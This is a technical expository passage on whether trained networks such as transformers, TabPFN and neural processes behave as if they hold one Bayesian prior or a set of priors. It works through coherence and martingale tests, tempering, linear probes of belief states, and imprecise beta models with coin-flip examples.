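A network that passes from one prior to another during training still gives a single probability at each checkpoint, so the shift is no reason to credit it with holding both priors at once. Suppose a network's training coins have biases 0.2 and 0.8, and it goes through a generalizing stage first (though with only two coins it probably wouldn't). After 7 heads in 10 flips, an early checkpoint would give heads a probability of 0.67, a late one 0.80, and one halfway between them about 0.73. A forecaster whose credal set contained both priors would instead report the whole range from 0.67 to 0.80.

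The models of Park and of Wurgaft and colleagues also count against the idea that a network holds a credal set. They describe a network at every moment by definite weights on the competing predictors, whereas a credal set assigns no weights to its members. Someone could save several checkpoints and treat their lowest and highest forecasts as an interval, but the interval would depend on which checkpoints that person chose, and the set would be that person's construction rather than a property of any one network.

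A network partway between the two predictors is still a problem for the single-prior view. A Bayesian unsure whether a sequence came from a training task or a new one would update the weights on the two predictors as the prompt grew. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the weights depend on the number of tasks and the length of training but not on the prompt, and an average with such fixed weights generally doesn't match the predictions of any prior.

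## Predictions that fit no prior

An average of forecasts with fixed weights can fail to match any prior. Suppose one forecaster of coin flips starts from the uniform prior and follows Laplace's rule, while another is certain that the bias is 0.9. A network outputs the average of their forecasts, with equal weights that never change. Its forecast of heads rises after heads and falls after tails, as it should, but no prior over coin biases produces those forecasts.

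Predictors can fail to fit any prior in different ways. Some define a single joint distribution over sequences that isn't exchangeable. Others imply different joint distributions depending on the order of the questions. A network may also update by a rule other than Bayes', for instance by giving each observation too little weight. The distinction matters because only conflicting answers about the same event guarantee a betting loss.

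### The fixed-weight average

Before any flips, the network's forecast of heads is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7. After a head, Laplace's rule gives 2/3 and the average is 0.783. After a tail, Laplace's rule gives 1/3 and the average is 0.617. The two mixed sequences therefore have different probabilities:

P(heads, then tails) = 0.7 × 0.217 = 0.152

P(tails, then heads) = 0.3 × 0.617 = 0.185

Under any prior on a coin's bias, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads are equally likely. Suppose a learner's forecast of heads is 0.7 at first, 0.783 after heads and 0.617 after tails. It then gives the two sequences different probabilities, 0.7 × 0.217 = 0.152 and 0.3 × 0.617 = 0.185. The forecasts also violate the martingale property, since the expected next forecast is 0.7 × 0.783 + 0.3 × 0.617 = 0.733 instead of 0.7. Both discrepancies are 0.033. The two discrepancies are always equal for two flips, because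 "heads first" and "heads second" both include the outcome of two heads, so their probabilities differ only through the mixed sequences.

A true mixture prior also starts with equal weights, but it updates them. A head raises the weight on the 0.9 coin from 0.5 to 0.64, and a tail lowers it to 0.17. The forecast becomes 0.817 after a head and 0.428 after a tail. Head-tail and tail-head then both have probability 0.128, and the expected next forecast is 0.7 again.

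| Predictor | First flip | After a head | After a tail | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True mixture | 0.700 | 0.817 | 0.428 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Fixed-weight average | 0.700 | 0.783 | 0.617 | 0.152 | 0.185 |
| Urn with one ball of each kind, no replacement | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last row shows forecasts for the two-ball urn from the discussion of de Finetti's theorem. They pass both tests, although no prior on a bias fits them. The forecasts are sound because they come from a prior that puts probability 1/2 on each of the two possible orders of the balls.

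The fixed-weight average gets worse with more data. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the true mixture gives the 0.9 coin almost no weight and predicts 0.70, while the fixed-weight average still predicts 0.80.

It also shows how predictive Monte Carlo can mislead. Each of the network's forecasts lies halfway between Laplace's forecast and 0.9, so the share of heads drifts upward when the network generates its own flips. The expected forecast rises from 0.700 to 0.733 after one flip, 0.754 after two and 0.87 after 100, and it approaches 0.9. With long enough rollouts, the recovered prior would be a spike at 0.9. But a Bayesian with that prior would forecast 0.9 from the start and ignore the flips, while the network starts at 0.7 and updates on them.

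### When conflicting forecasts guarantee a loss

Suppose Alice and Bob each flip the same coin once, out of sight, and a bookmaker uses the fixed-weight average to set prices. A ticket pays $100 if Alice's flip is heads and Bob's is tails. If a customer asks about Alice first, the bookmaker prices the ticket at 0.7 × 0.217 × $100 = $15.17. If the customer asks about Bob first, the bookmaker prices the same ticket at 0.3 × 0.617 × $100 = $18.50. The bookmaker will buy or sell at either price, so the customer can buy at $15.17, sell at $18.50 and keep $3.33 however the flips land.

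The network forecasts only one flip at a time, so the customer has to build the ticket from two bets. The first is on Alice's flip and the second is on Bob's. If Alice's flip is tails, the bookmaker cancels the second bet and returns the stake. Arguments of this kind go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who used them to defend the rules of probability.

A bettor can guarantee a profit only by asking the network for forecasts in both orders. If the network only ever forecasts the first flip and then the second, it gives one price for each sequence. By the chain rule, those prices come from a single joint distribution, so nobody can profit with certainty. The fixed-weight average can then be read as a coherent belief that the coin tends to land heads more often as time passes, though this is a poor belief about an ordinary coin.

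Limited capacity can produce the same kind of fault. The network in the earlier example, which uses only the last five flips, gives heads a probability of 1/7 after one head followed by five tails, and 2/7 after five tails followed by one head. No prior over biases can produce both forecasts, although the network still defines a valid joint distribution, in which each flip depends on the previous five.

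### Neural processes and the order of questions

Conflicting answers are a practical concern for models that forecast several unknowns from one dataset. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (Bruinsma, 2022) describes neural processes as models that use a neural network to map datasets directly to predictions, a description that also fits prior-data fitted networks. The simplest kind, the conditional neural process, encodes each observed input-output pair as a list of numbers and averages the lists. It then uses the average to compute a separate normal distribution for each query.

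*On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) examines two requirements that a model's forecasts must meet to come from one distribution over functions. If the model forecasts house prices, its forecast for one house must not change because the user also asks about a second. Adding the second house's actual price to the dataset must also have the same effect as conditioning the joint forecast on that price. A conditional neural process meets the first requirement because it forecasts each price separately. It fails the second if the user multiplies the separate forecasts to get a joint one, because the product treats the two prices as independent. Conditioning the product on one price leaves the forecast for the other unchanged, but running the network again with the new price in the dataset changes it.

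Bruinsma's remedy is to sample one output, add it to the dataset and then forecast the next query. This gives dependent forecasts without changing training, but the joint forecast can then vary with the order of the queries, as it does for Alice and Bob. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, say that this design loses consistency, as do networks that apply attention between queries, where asking about a second house can change the forecast for the first. Their main model avoids both problems for a given dataset by sampling one complete set of weights for a second network and using it for all queries. They also describe an extension with attention between queries, but leave "process" out of its name because the extension isn't consistent.

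### What the 1/n² bound measures

Young proposes to measure inconsistency by a conditioning consistency gap, which is the KL divergence from the forecast without a new data point to the forecast with it. With a linear decoder and constant variance, the gap after n points is

Δ = ‖W(h − r)‖² / 2σ²(n + 1)²

Here r is the average encoding of the n points, h is the encoding of the new point, W is the decoder and σ² is the forecast variance. Adding one item to an average of n moves the average by 1/(n + 1) of the difference between the item and the old average, and for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Young extends the 1/n² rate to smooth nonlinear decoders and constructs cases that attain it. For 100 points and constants of 1, the gap is on the order of 10⁻⁴ nats.

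The mathematics looks right, but the gap measures how much the forecast moves, not how incoherent it is, and an exact Bayesian's forecast moves too. Laplace's rule comes from a prior and is fully coherent, yet another head after 7 heads in 10 flips moves its forecast from 0.667 to 0.692, a gap of 0.0015 nats. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the gap is about 0.00002 nats, so it falls at roughly the rate of Young's bound. The fixed-weight average has a gap of only 0.0005 nats after 7 heads in 10 flips, so by this measure it would look three times as consistent as Laplace's rule.

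Young concedes part of this in a remark, noting that a gap of zero would mean the model ignores new evidence. But Young later describes the gap as the update's distance from anything a valid conditioning rule could produce, which the example of Laplace's rule contradicts. The gap measures only the error from multiplying the separate forecasts as if the queries were independent. The same error would arise with an exact Bayesian's separate forecasts.

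A better measure would compare the probabilities of the same two outcomes in each order. After 7 heads in 10 flips, Laplace's rule gives "heads, then tails" and "tails, then heads" the same probability, 0.205, while the fixed-weight average gives 0.160 and 0.164. Young's bound still helps somewhat, because if no new point moves a forecast much, the order of two outcomes can't matter much either. But small discrepancies can add up over many steps, as they do when the fixed-weight average drifts from 0.7 toward 0.9. Young finds the largest gaps with fewer than ten data points. Order effects may also be largest there, but confirming this would require measuring them separately.

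### Tempered posteriors in long contexts

A tempered posterior multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power α, so with α = 1/2 each observation has half its usual influence. This is a departure from Bayes' rule, but forecasts don't always reveal it. With the uniform prior and α = 1/2, the forecast of heads after k heads in n flips is

(k/2 + 1)/(n/2 + 2) = (k + 2)/(n + 4)

An ordinary Bayesian whose prior counts as two heads and two tails makes exactly this forecast, so nobody could tell from the forecasts whether a network had the uniform prior and learned too slowly or had a stronger prior and learned correctly.

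With other priors, tempering is detectable from the predictions. For a bag with equal numbers of coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, tempering with α = 1/2 gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.096 and heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.100. Under any prior over biases, untempered Bayesian prediction would give the two sequences equal probability.

Cannella and colleagues found tempering in their accident-rate transformers when the input was longer than in training. For a training length n and a test length n_test, their theory gives α = n/n_test. The architecture explains this. The transformer has no positional encoding or mask, and its attention takes weighted averages over the whole input. Those averages depend on the proportions in the data and not on the amount, so the estimates stay the same if every observation appears ten times instead of once.

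A network trained only on datasets of 100 coin flips would treat 700 heads in 1,000 flips like 70 heads in 100. It would forecast a 0.696 probability of heads on the next flip, instead of the exact 0.700. The difference is larger after 1,000 heads in a row, when the network would give tails a probability of about 1%, ten times the exact figure.

To check the theory, Cannella and colleagues compared their transformer's estimates with those of Bayesians who used different values of α. For every combination of lengths they show, the estimates were closest when α was near n/n_test. The transformers' regret also fits the theory. It kept falling for a while beyond the training length and then sometimes leveled off, as expected if more data no longer increased the effective sample size.

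Because α now changes with the length of the input, no single prior over biases can reproduce the forecasts. With a training length of 10 and an input of ten heads, the tempered forecasts give "heads, then tails" a probability of 0.076 and "tails, then heads" 0.070, while any single prior over biases would make the two equal. Still, the network departs from Bayes' rule in a simple and predictable way, so it is more useful to describe it as using the training prior with weakened evidence than to say it has no prior. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, which have causal masks and usually positional encodings.

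### The price of order sensitivity

Positional encodings cause a different problem by letting a transformer distinguish the third example from the tenth, which matters for text but not for a set of coin flips. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, traced order sensitivity to the positional encoding by training small networks from scratch with different encodings. They accept that a model whose forecasts change when someone shuffles independent examples isn't an exact Bayesian, but ask how much this order sensitivity increases log loss.

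As in the derivation for meta-training, the expected extra loss over the exact Bayesian forecast is a KL divergence. Chlon and colleagues split it, at each position in the sequence, into two parts:

average loss from one random ordering = loss after averaging over orderings + cost of using a single ordering

For example, suppose the exact forecast of heads is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 when it reads the examples in one order and 0.8 in the other. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.7, which removes the error. Using one order chosen at random raises the expected log loss by 0.025 nats per prediction.

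They tested two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and first mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each forecast. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. The larger model's forecast probability of heads was off by about three percentage points on average. Both results are good, but they leave room for order effects. Chlon and colleagues prove an inequality under which an average extra loss of 0.011 bits allows forecasts from two random orderings to differ by up to 12 percentage points (root mean square).

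The test also gives little evidence about which prior the models match. After 179 heads in 256 flips, Laplace's rule and a prior that counts as half a head and half a tail predict probabilities of heads that differ by less than 0.001. Short prompts are more informative, and on those the models' forecasts were clearly closer to Bayesian forecasts than to the raw frequency of each symbol.

Chlon and colleagues treat a zero cost of ordering as equivalent to exact exchangeability, but it is only necessary. The fixed-weight average depends on the counts of heads and tails and not on their order, so shuffling the prompt never changes its forecast and averaging over orderings gains nothing. Its failure appears only when one compares the two orders in which the *next* flips could fall. Shuffling tests alone would therefore miss it. (Martingale tests can detect it, and Falck and colleagues ran such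 tests on language models, which a later section covers.)

### Coherence tests on TabPFN

TabPFN ignores row order by design, so the interesting tests measure how its forecasts change when it receives further data sampled from the model itself. Aswadi and colleagues review these tests. Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer found that TabPFN violates the martingale property, so they used it only for the starting forecast and made all later updates with a different rule that has the property. *PFN-TS* (2026), which uses such networks to choose actions under uncertainty, reports that neither TabPFN nor a similar model, TabICL, satisfies the martingale property exactly.

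An exact Bayesian's forecast has zero drift, meaning that its expected change at the next step is zero. Other researchers have tried weaker conditions. Kenyon Ng and colleagues tested one that requires the drift to fade to zero, and found that TabPFN departs from it. Yet the intervals they computed from TabPFN's rollouts contained the true values about as often as they should, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

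The quasi-martingale condition requires the expected size of the drift, summed over all steps, to be finite. Fortini and colleagues call tests of this condition on TabPFN inconclusive, because estimating the drift reliably takes an enormous number of simulations. Even with much more computation, the tests would cover only finitely many steps of an infinite sum. Fortini and colleagues' bell-curve approximation relies on a still weaker condition, which lets positive and negative drifts cancel, but Aswadi and colleagues report that tests on TabPFN remain inconclusive.

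A positive result on these weaker conditions would be only limited evidence that a learner holds a single prior. The drift of the fixed-weight average shrinks fast enough to satisfy the quasi-martingale condition, even though no prior fits its forecasts. It narrowly fails a stricter version that *PFN-TS* assumes, which multiplies the drift after i observations by √i. The quasi-martingale condition concerns long-run behavior, so it doesn't ensure that the early forecasts come from the same prior as the late ones.

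These tests establish that no prior exactly fits TabPFN's predictions, but they don't show how much this matters in practice. They don't measure how much accuracy TabPFN loses by being incoherent, or whether some prior would closely reproduce its forecasts.

### Why incoherence is not imprecision

The two ticket prices, $15.17 and $18.50, work in the opposite way from the interval that a credal set would give. Someone with a credal set whose probabilities for the event run from 0.152 to 0.185 will buy the ticket for at most $15.17, sell it for at least $18.50, and decline to trade at prices in between, so they never buy it for more than they would sell it for. The bookmaker with the fixed-weight average can end up buying at $18.50 and selling at $15.17, which loses $3.33 per ticket.

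The gaps also have different sources. A credal set is wide when there is little evidence to choose between its priors, each of which passes every test in this section. The spread of an incoherent network's answers depends instead on its architecture and training. A network with a positional encoding might change its forecast if the flips of a coin known to be fair are shuffled, even though a credal set for that coin would have no width. A network that matches Laplace's rule exactly gives the same answer in every order, even before the first flip, when it has no evidence about the coin.

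Someone could still collect a network's forecasts over many orderings and report the lowest and highest. The range would be a useful warning about the network's reliability, but it would not represent a set of priors.

### The nearest prior

When a network fits no prior exactly, we can look for the prior whose forecasts are closest to the network's. A natural measure of distance is the total KL divergence over a sequence. For the fixed-weight average over two flips, the closest priors give head-tail and tail-head each the average of their two probabilities, 0.168. Many priors do this, and they all forecast heads with probability 0.717 on the first flip, 0.765 after a head and 0.594 after a tail. The remaining distance is only 0.0017 nats over the two flips, so these priors describe the network well for most purposes.

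"The nearest prior" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the length of the sequences and the source of the data. If the network generates its own data, the nearest prior moves toward a spike at 0.9 as the sequences get longer. If the data come from a real coin of bias 0.7, the network's forecasts settle at 0.8, and a prior that is certain of 0.8 eventually matches them. With a coin of bias 0.3, the forecasts settle at 0.6, so a different prior is needed to match them. If the data come from the training distribution, prompts outside it have little effect on which prior is nearest, including those on which Aswadi and colleagues' regression network matched neither reference posterior.

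A nearest prior always exists, but it may be far from the learner's predictions. For the two-ball urn, the nearest prior is certainty that the coin is fair, which is 0.69 nats away. Under that prior, the forecast for the second draw is 0.5, while under the urn model it is either 0 or 1.

We can reasonably attribute an approximate prior to a network if the distance between its predictions and those of the nearest prior is small, and if that prior stays much the same across lengths and data sources. The distance must be small compared with the distance between rival priors, which can be tiny, as in Feder and Urbanke's coin experiment.

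## Whether networks represent beliefs over tasks internally

A network whose forecasts fit a prior, exactly or nearly, does not necessarily represent a posterior over tasks in its activations. This matters because the same forecast can go with different levels of uncertainty about the task. Under a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, the forecast of heads is 0.5 both before any flips and after 50 heads in 100 flips, but the posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.05. A process that chooses between bets could treat these two cases differently only if something in the network distinguishes them.

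### Linear probes and hidden states

Researchers usually test whether a network represents beliefs over tasks with a linear probe. They run the network on many prompts, record the activations a at one place in the network, and compute the exact posterior b for each prompt. They then find the matrix W and vector c that minimize the squared error between Wa + c and b. They test the probe on prompts left out of the fit, often scoring it by R², the share of the variation in b that it predicts. In a transformer, a usually comes from the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position to which every layer adds its output. Fitting the probe requires the true posterior, as Aswadi and colleagues point out, whereas their own rollouts need only the network's outputs.

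Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, applied linear probes to transformers trained on hidden Markov models. Such a model has a hidden state that can change at every step, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. An observer who knows the model but not its state updates a row of state probabilities η after each token x by

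η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾

where row i, column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. A task is a hidden state that never changes, so the formula covers tasks too. For equal numbers of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, one head turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.2, 0.8), as Bayes' rule requires.

Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. The exact posteriors form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each state. Using a probe, the researchers found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the prompts, the probe mapped everything to the center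 of the triangle.

For Mess3, however, the posterior is a linear function of the next-token probabilities. Any network that forecasts well must have those probabilities available near its output, so a probe could recover the posterior from the forecast alone. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. An observer who joins partway through can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Distances between the decoded belief states matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole posterior, and the probe succeeded only with the activations of all layers joined together.

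This is good evidence that activations can carry more information than the next-token forecast. But the posteriors were over the current state of one fixed process. Shai and colleagues expected similar results for mixtures of processes, where the network must also infer which process it is seeing, but they left that case to later work. They also didn't test whether the network used the information.

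### How the layers compute a posterior

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each posterior is computed from the one before. Attention instead processes all earlier positions at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer can do under this restriction. For a hidden state S at position d and tokens z₁ to z_d, their formula is

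P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | zₛ) − P(S)]

Each token contributes a correction as if it were the only evidence. For the two coins, each head adds 0.3 to the probability of the 0.8 coin, so two heads give 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, while the exact posterior is 0.94. A step after attention must therefore adjust the sum toward the posterior. In the one-layer transformers studied, the feedforward layer, which transforms each position separately, made this adjustment.

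The theory also predicts the network's attention weights. In Mess3, each state moves to each of the other two with probability x, and a token's influence n steps later should be proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The measured weights followed this pattern closely. When x exceeds 1/3, the influence alternates in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. In that case, a network with one attention head represented the posterior incompletely, and adding a second head fixed this. These predictions about the mechanism are stronger evidence than a good probe score, though they cover only small networks and one family of processes.

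*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) includes a problem in which the task itself is unknown. Each sequence uses a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, revealed one pair at a time. For a new input, every unused output is equally probable. A six-layer transformer's forecasts were on average 0.0008 nats from the exact ones. Removing any one layer made the error in the forecast's entropy more than ten times larger, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important.

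They also trained probes to predict the entropy of the posterior, a measure of its spread, and found that the feedforward layers improved these predictions most. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to looking for the spread itself. But in the matching problem, if no input repeats, the entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, and the network receives position numbers as part of its input. A probe could therefore read the entropy from the position. The network also doesn't need a posterior over the 20! possible matchings to make the exact forecast, since a list of used outputs is enough. In their hidden Markov experiments, a header gives the network the parameters of the process, so it has to infer only the current state.

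The term "belief state" can obscure this difference. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as any summary of the history that preserves everything relevant to predicting the future. For coin flips, the counts of heads and tails alone would qualify.

### From decodable to used

A probe can recover information that a network does not use in its forecasts, as the counts recovered from an untrained LSTM showed. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) therefore includes an untrained transformer among its comparisons. A more direct test is to change the activations so that they encode a different posterior and check whether the forecast changes to match.

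In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues trained in 2024. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe (which penalizes large weights) and directions trained to change the network's output as intended.

| Method | Squared error in decoding the posterior | Squared error of the forecast after intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
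| Ordinary probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decoded the posterior about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but changing the activations along the ordinary probe's directions had almost no effect on the forecast. The ordinary probe also decoded better on held-out data, so testing there didn't expose the problem.

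The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. Once the activations are expressed along uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

covariance with the posterior / (variance of the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for the ordinary probe. A direction with variance and covariance both equal to 0.0001 gets a weight of 1, the same as a direction where both equal 1. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.99. The ordinary probe can therefore rely on directions along which the activations barely vary. Because its weights there are so large, a tiny change in the activations is enough to alter the decoded posterior, and the network's output hardly responds.

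Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern when they decoded people's birth years from the language model Llama-2-7B. Intervening with the ordinary probe was no better than doing nothing, while the ridge probe roughly halved the error. They chose the ridge penalty by its intervention results, so their success doesn't mean that any ridge probe would work.

Their result corrects the 2024 study's method more than its conclusion, since the network does respond to changes in other directions that encode the posterior. However, the successful interventions on Mess3 are weaker evidence than they seem, because changing the encoded posterior there is hard to distinguish from changing the forecast directly. Emneby and colleagues intervened at the last step before the output, where the activations must already determine the forecast, and in Mess3 the forecast and the posterior are linearly equivalent.

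In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behavior of two interacting agents, each with its own hidden state. Probes decoded the posteriors about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the encoded posterior about one agent with the posterior from a different sequence, the forecast moved about 98% of the way from its original value to the exact forecast for the new combination. This intervention did not work on every process they tried.

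### Language models and the missing test for spread

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes on the models' activations decoded the posterior over hidden states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the posterior better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the probes were decoding more than the next-token forecast. The models' outputs did not use all of this information. Across the four families, the predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as forecasts computed from the true process using only the last four or so tokens.

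Balcells and colleagues intervened by fitting a map from posteriors to activations, the reverse of a probe. This largely avoids the problem with low-variance directions, because the regression never divides by the variance of the activations. When they inserted a different posterior in the later layers, the model's forecasts often matched that posterior about as well as the unmodified model's forecasts matched the true process. Inserting a random posterior did not move the forecasts toward the intended target.

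These posteriors are over the state of a process, not over which process generated the tokens. Balcells and colleagues distinguish the two. They fitted their probes only after 15,000 tokens, when the forecasts had stopped improving and the model had presumably settled on a process. A posterior over tasks would be most visible much earlier, while several processes were still plausible.

Realistic text adds another difficulty. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a student model trained on text from a teacher model steered by a hidden eight-state variable. A ridge probe recovered an optimal observer's posterior from the student. But the probe's R² was only about 0.08 lower on a control model that had seen the eight states as often as the student had. The researchers attribute this difference to the student's knowledge of the transitions between states. Most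 of the decodable posterior therefore didn't depend on having learned those transitions.

It is still unclear whether any of these models uses the spread of a posterior. Balcells and colleagues also changed the encoded posterior in ways that left the next-token prediction the same. They could detect the change in later layers but could not establish whether it affected predictions at later positions. A transformer has less need to carry such information forward than a recurrent network, because it can access the earlier tokens whenever it makes a prediction.

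Probing a network on coin flips can't settle whether it represents a posterior over the coin's bias. For a given number of flips, the forecast rises with the number of heads under any prior that leaves the bias uncertain, so forecast and position together determine the whole posterior. Under the uniform prior, for instance, the posterior variance is p(1 − p)/(n + 3) after n flips, where p is the forecast. A flexible probe could compute the spread from those two numbers even if the network never did.

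Regression would allow a better test. Suppose a task has two coefficients, each with a standard normal prior, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains one input-output pair whose output is 0. An input of (1, 0) narrows the posterior for only the first coefficient, and an input of (0, 1) narrows it for only the second. The two prompts give identical forecast distributions for a new input of (1, 1), but for a new input of (1, 0), the forecast variance is 0.45 after the first prompt and 1.25 after the second. Researchers could swap the encoded posteriors between prompts while leaving the (1, 1) forecast unchanged, then check whether the variance at (1, 0) changes to the other prompt's value.

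### What several unweighted priors would look like

A network can hold several beliefs in separate parts and still have a single prior. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Factored Representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs were merged into a single token. A joint posterior over all five varies in 242 dimensions, but the network's activations settled into about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. The posteriors for these processes multiply to give a single joint distribution, whereas a credal set contains rival distributions over the same thing.

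Decoding the posteriors of two rival priors from a network would not show that it holds both priors, either. Suppose one prior on a coin's bias is uniform and the other is Beta(10, 10), which adds ten heads and ten tails to the observed counts. After k heads in 10 flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1)/12 under the first prior and (k + 10)/30 under the second. Both are linear in k, so a linear probe could decode both from any network that keeps a count of heads, including one trained only on uniformly distributed biases. Balcells and colleagues found something similar in language models. Activations on a sequence from one process also predicted the posteriors that an observer would compute by assuming a different version of the process, and predicted them better than the sequence's true posteriors could.

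Interventions would have to show that the network computes the rival forecasts separately and uses each of them. They would also have to rule out that the network combines them in a weighted average. If the weights follow Bayes' rule, the network has a mixture prior, and if they never change, its forecast is the fixed-weight average that fits no prior over biases.

If a network represented an unweighted set of forecasts, its behavior would depend on the extremes of that set. Suppose a network encodes three forecasts for the probability of heads, 0.57, 0.63 and 0.67, and uses them to decide whether to accept a bet on heads. If it decides by the lowest forecast, raising 0.63 to 0.65 should make no difference, while raising 0.57 to 0.59 could change its decision. If it uses a weighted average, either change should shift the average in proportion to that forecast's weight, and so could change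 the decision. None of these studies looked for this pattern. The probing experiments took their targets from known processes with definite probabilities, and the interventions measured changes in a single forecast distribution.

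## Whether a mixture prior can stand in for a credal set

A mixture prior and a credal set can contain the same candidates. For coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, the equal mixture differs from the credal set only in giving each bias a weight of ½. If a forecaster with those weights can do everything a forecaster with the set can, there is little reason to look for sets of priors in a trained network.

### Forecasts of one flip and of several

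The equal mixture gives the same forecast for the next flip as a fair coin, but its joint forecasts keep the spread that the credal set shows as an interval. Its probability of two heads in a row is 0.34, which is 0.09 higher than a fair coin's. This difference equals the variance of the bias, since each coin's bias is 0.3 from the average. A network that outputs one forecast at a time would also show this variance, because its forecast of heads would rise from 0.5 to 0.68 after one head, and 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

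Some events also have the same probability under every member of the set. For example, two flips of the same coin match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, whichever coin it is.

A mixture can also represent doubt about its own weights. Suppose a large bag holds coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and someone draws two coins and flips each once. A forecaster who knows that the bag holds equal numbers of both kinds gives two heads a probability of 0.25. A forecaster who treats every possible share of 0.8 coins as equally likely gives 0.28, because a head from one coin suggests that the bag holds many 0.8 coins. The two forecasters make the same predictions about repeated flips of a single coin. So a single prior can express some of the ignorance that people want a set to express, but the effect appears only in predictions about several coins. Treating every share as equally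 likely is also still a precise claim, since it gives a probability of exactly 10% to a share between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Learning with and without weights

Three heads in a row are 64 times as probable with the 0.8 coin as with the 0.2 coin. After three heads, the equal mixture puts a weight of 0.985 on the 0.8 coin, and its probability of heads on the next toss is 0.79.

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. A prior that is certain of 0.2 stays certain of it, and likewise for 0.8, so the forecasts from the set of all mixtures still span 0.2 to 0.8 after three heads, or even a thousand. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Removing the priors that are certain doesn't prevent it, because the set still contains priors with arbitrarily small weights on the 0.8 coin. A prior with a weight of 0.00026 on that coin, for example, still forecasts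 only 0.21 after three heads.

The interval can narrow with data if the set excludes such extreme priors. If the weight on the 0.8 coin has to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, three heads narrow the interval from 0.26–0.74 to 0.73–0.80. Another remedy is to discard priors that predicted the data badly. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the models whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best model's. Applying this rule to the priors here with α = 0.1 removes every prior that gives the 0.8 coin a weight below 0.086, and the interval after three heads becomes 0.71–0.80.

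Choosing α involves a trade-off, which Löhr and colleagues illustrate with a fair coin that lands heads in 6 of 10 flips. The true bias of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes it. A lower threshold would keep it but widen the set. The remedy also gives some support to the defenders of mixtures, since it ranks candidates by the same likelihoods that would update their weights in a mixture.

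### Walley's interval for an unknown coin

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a credal set that starts from complete ignorance and still learns. It is the imprecise Dirichlet model, and its version for two outcomes is the imprecise beta model. Every prior in the set counts as s imaginary flips, of which a share t landed heads. All the priors have the same s, but t can be anything between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the prior with share t forecasts heads with probability

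(k + st)/(n + s)

Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives the interval from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, the interval is 0 to 1 before any flips. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it runs from 7/12 to 9/12, with Laplace's estimate of 8/12 in the middle. After 70 heads in 100 flips, it narrows to between 0.69 and 0.71. Each prior in the set has the weight of only two flips, so the data soon outweighs it.

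| Flips seen | Equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 | All mixtures of 0.2 and 0.8 | Mixtures with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 | Imprecise beta model, s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.20–0.80 | 0.26–0.74 | 0–1 |
| 3 heads | 0.79 | 0.20–0.80 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.60–1 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.20–0.80 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.58–0.75 |

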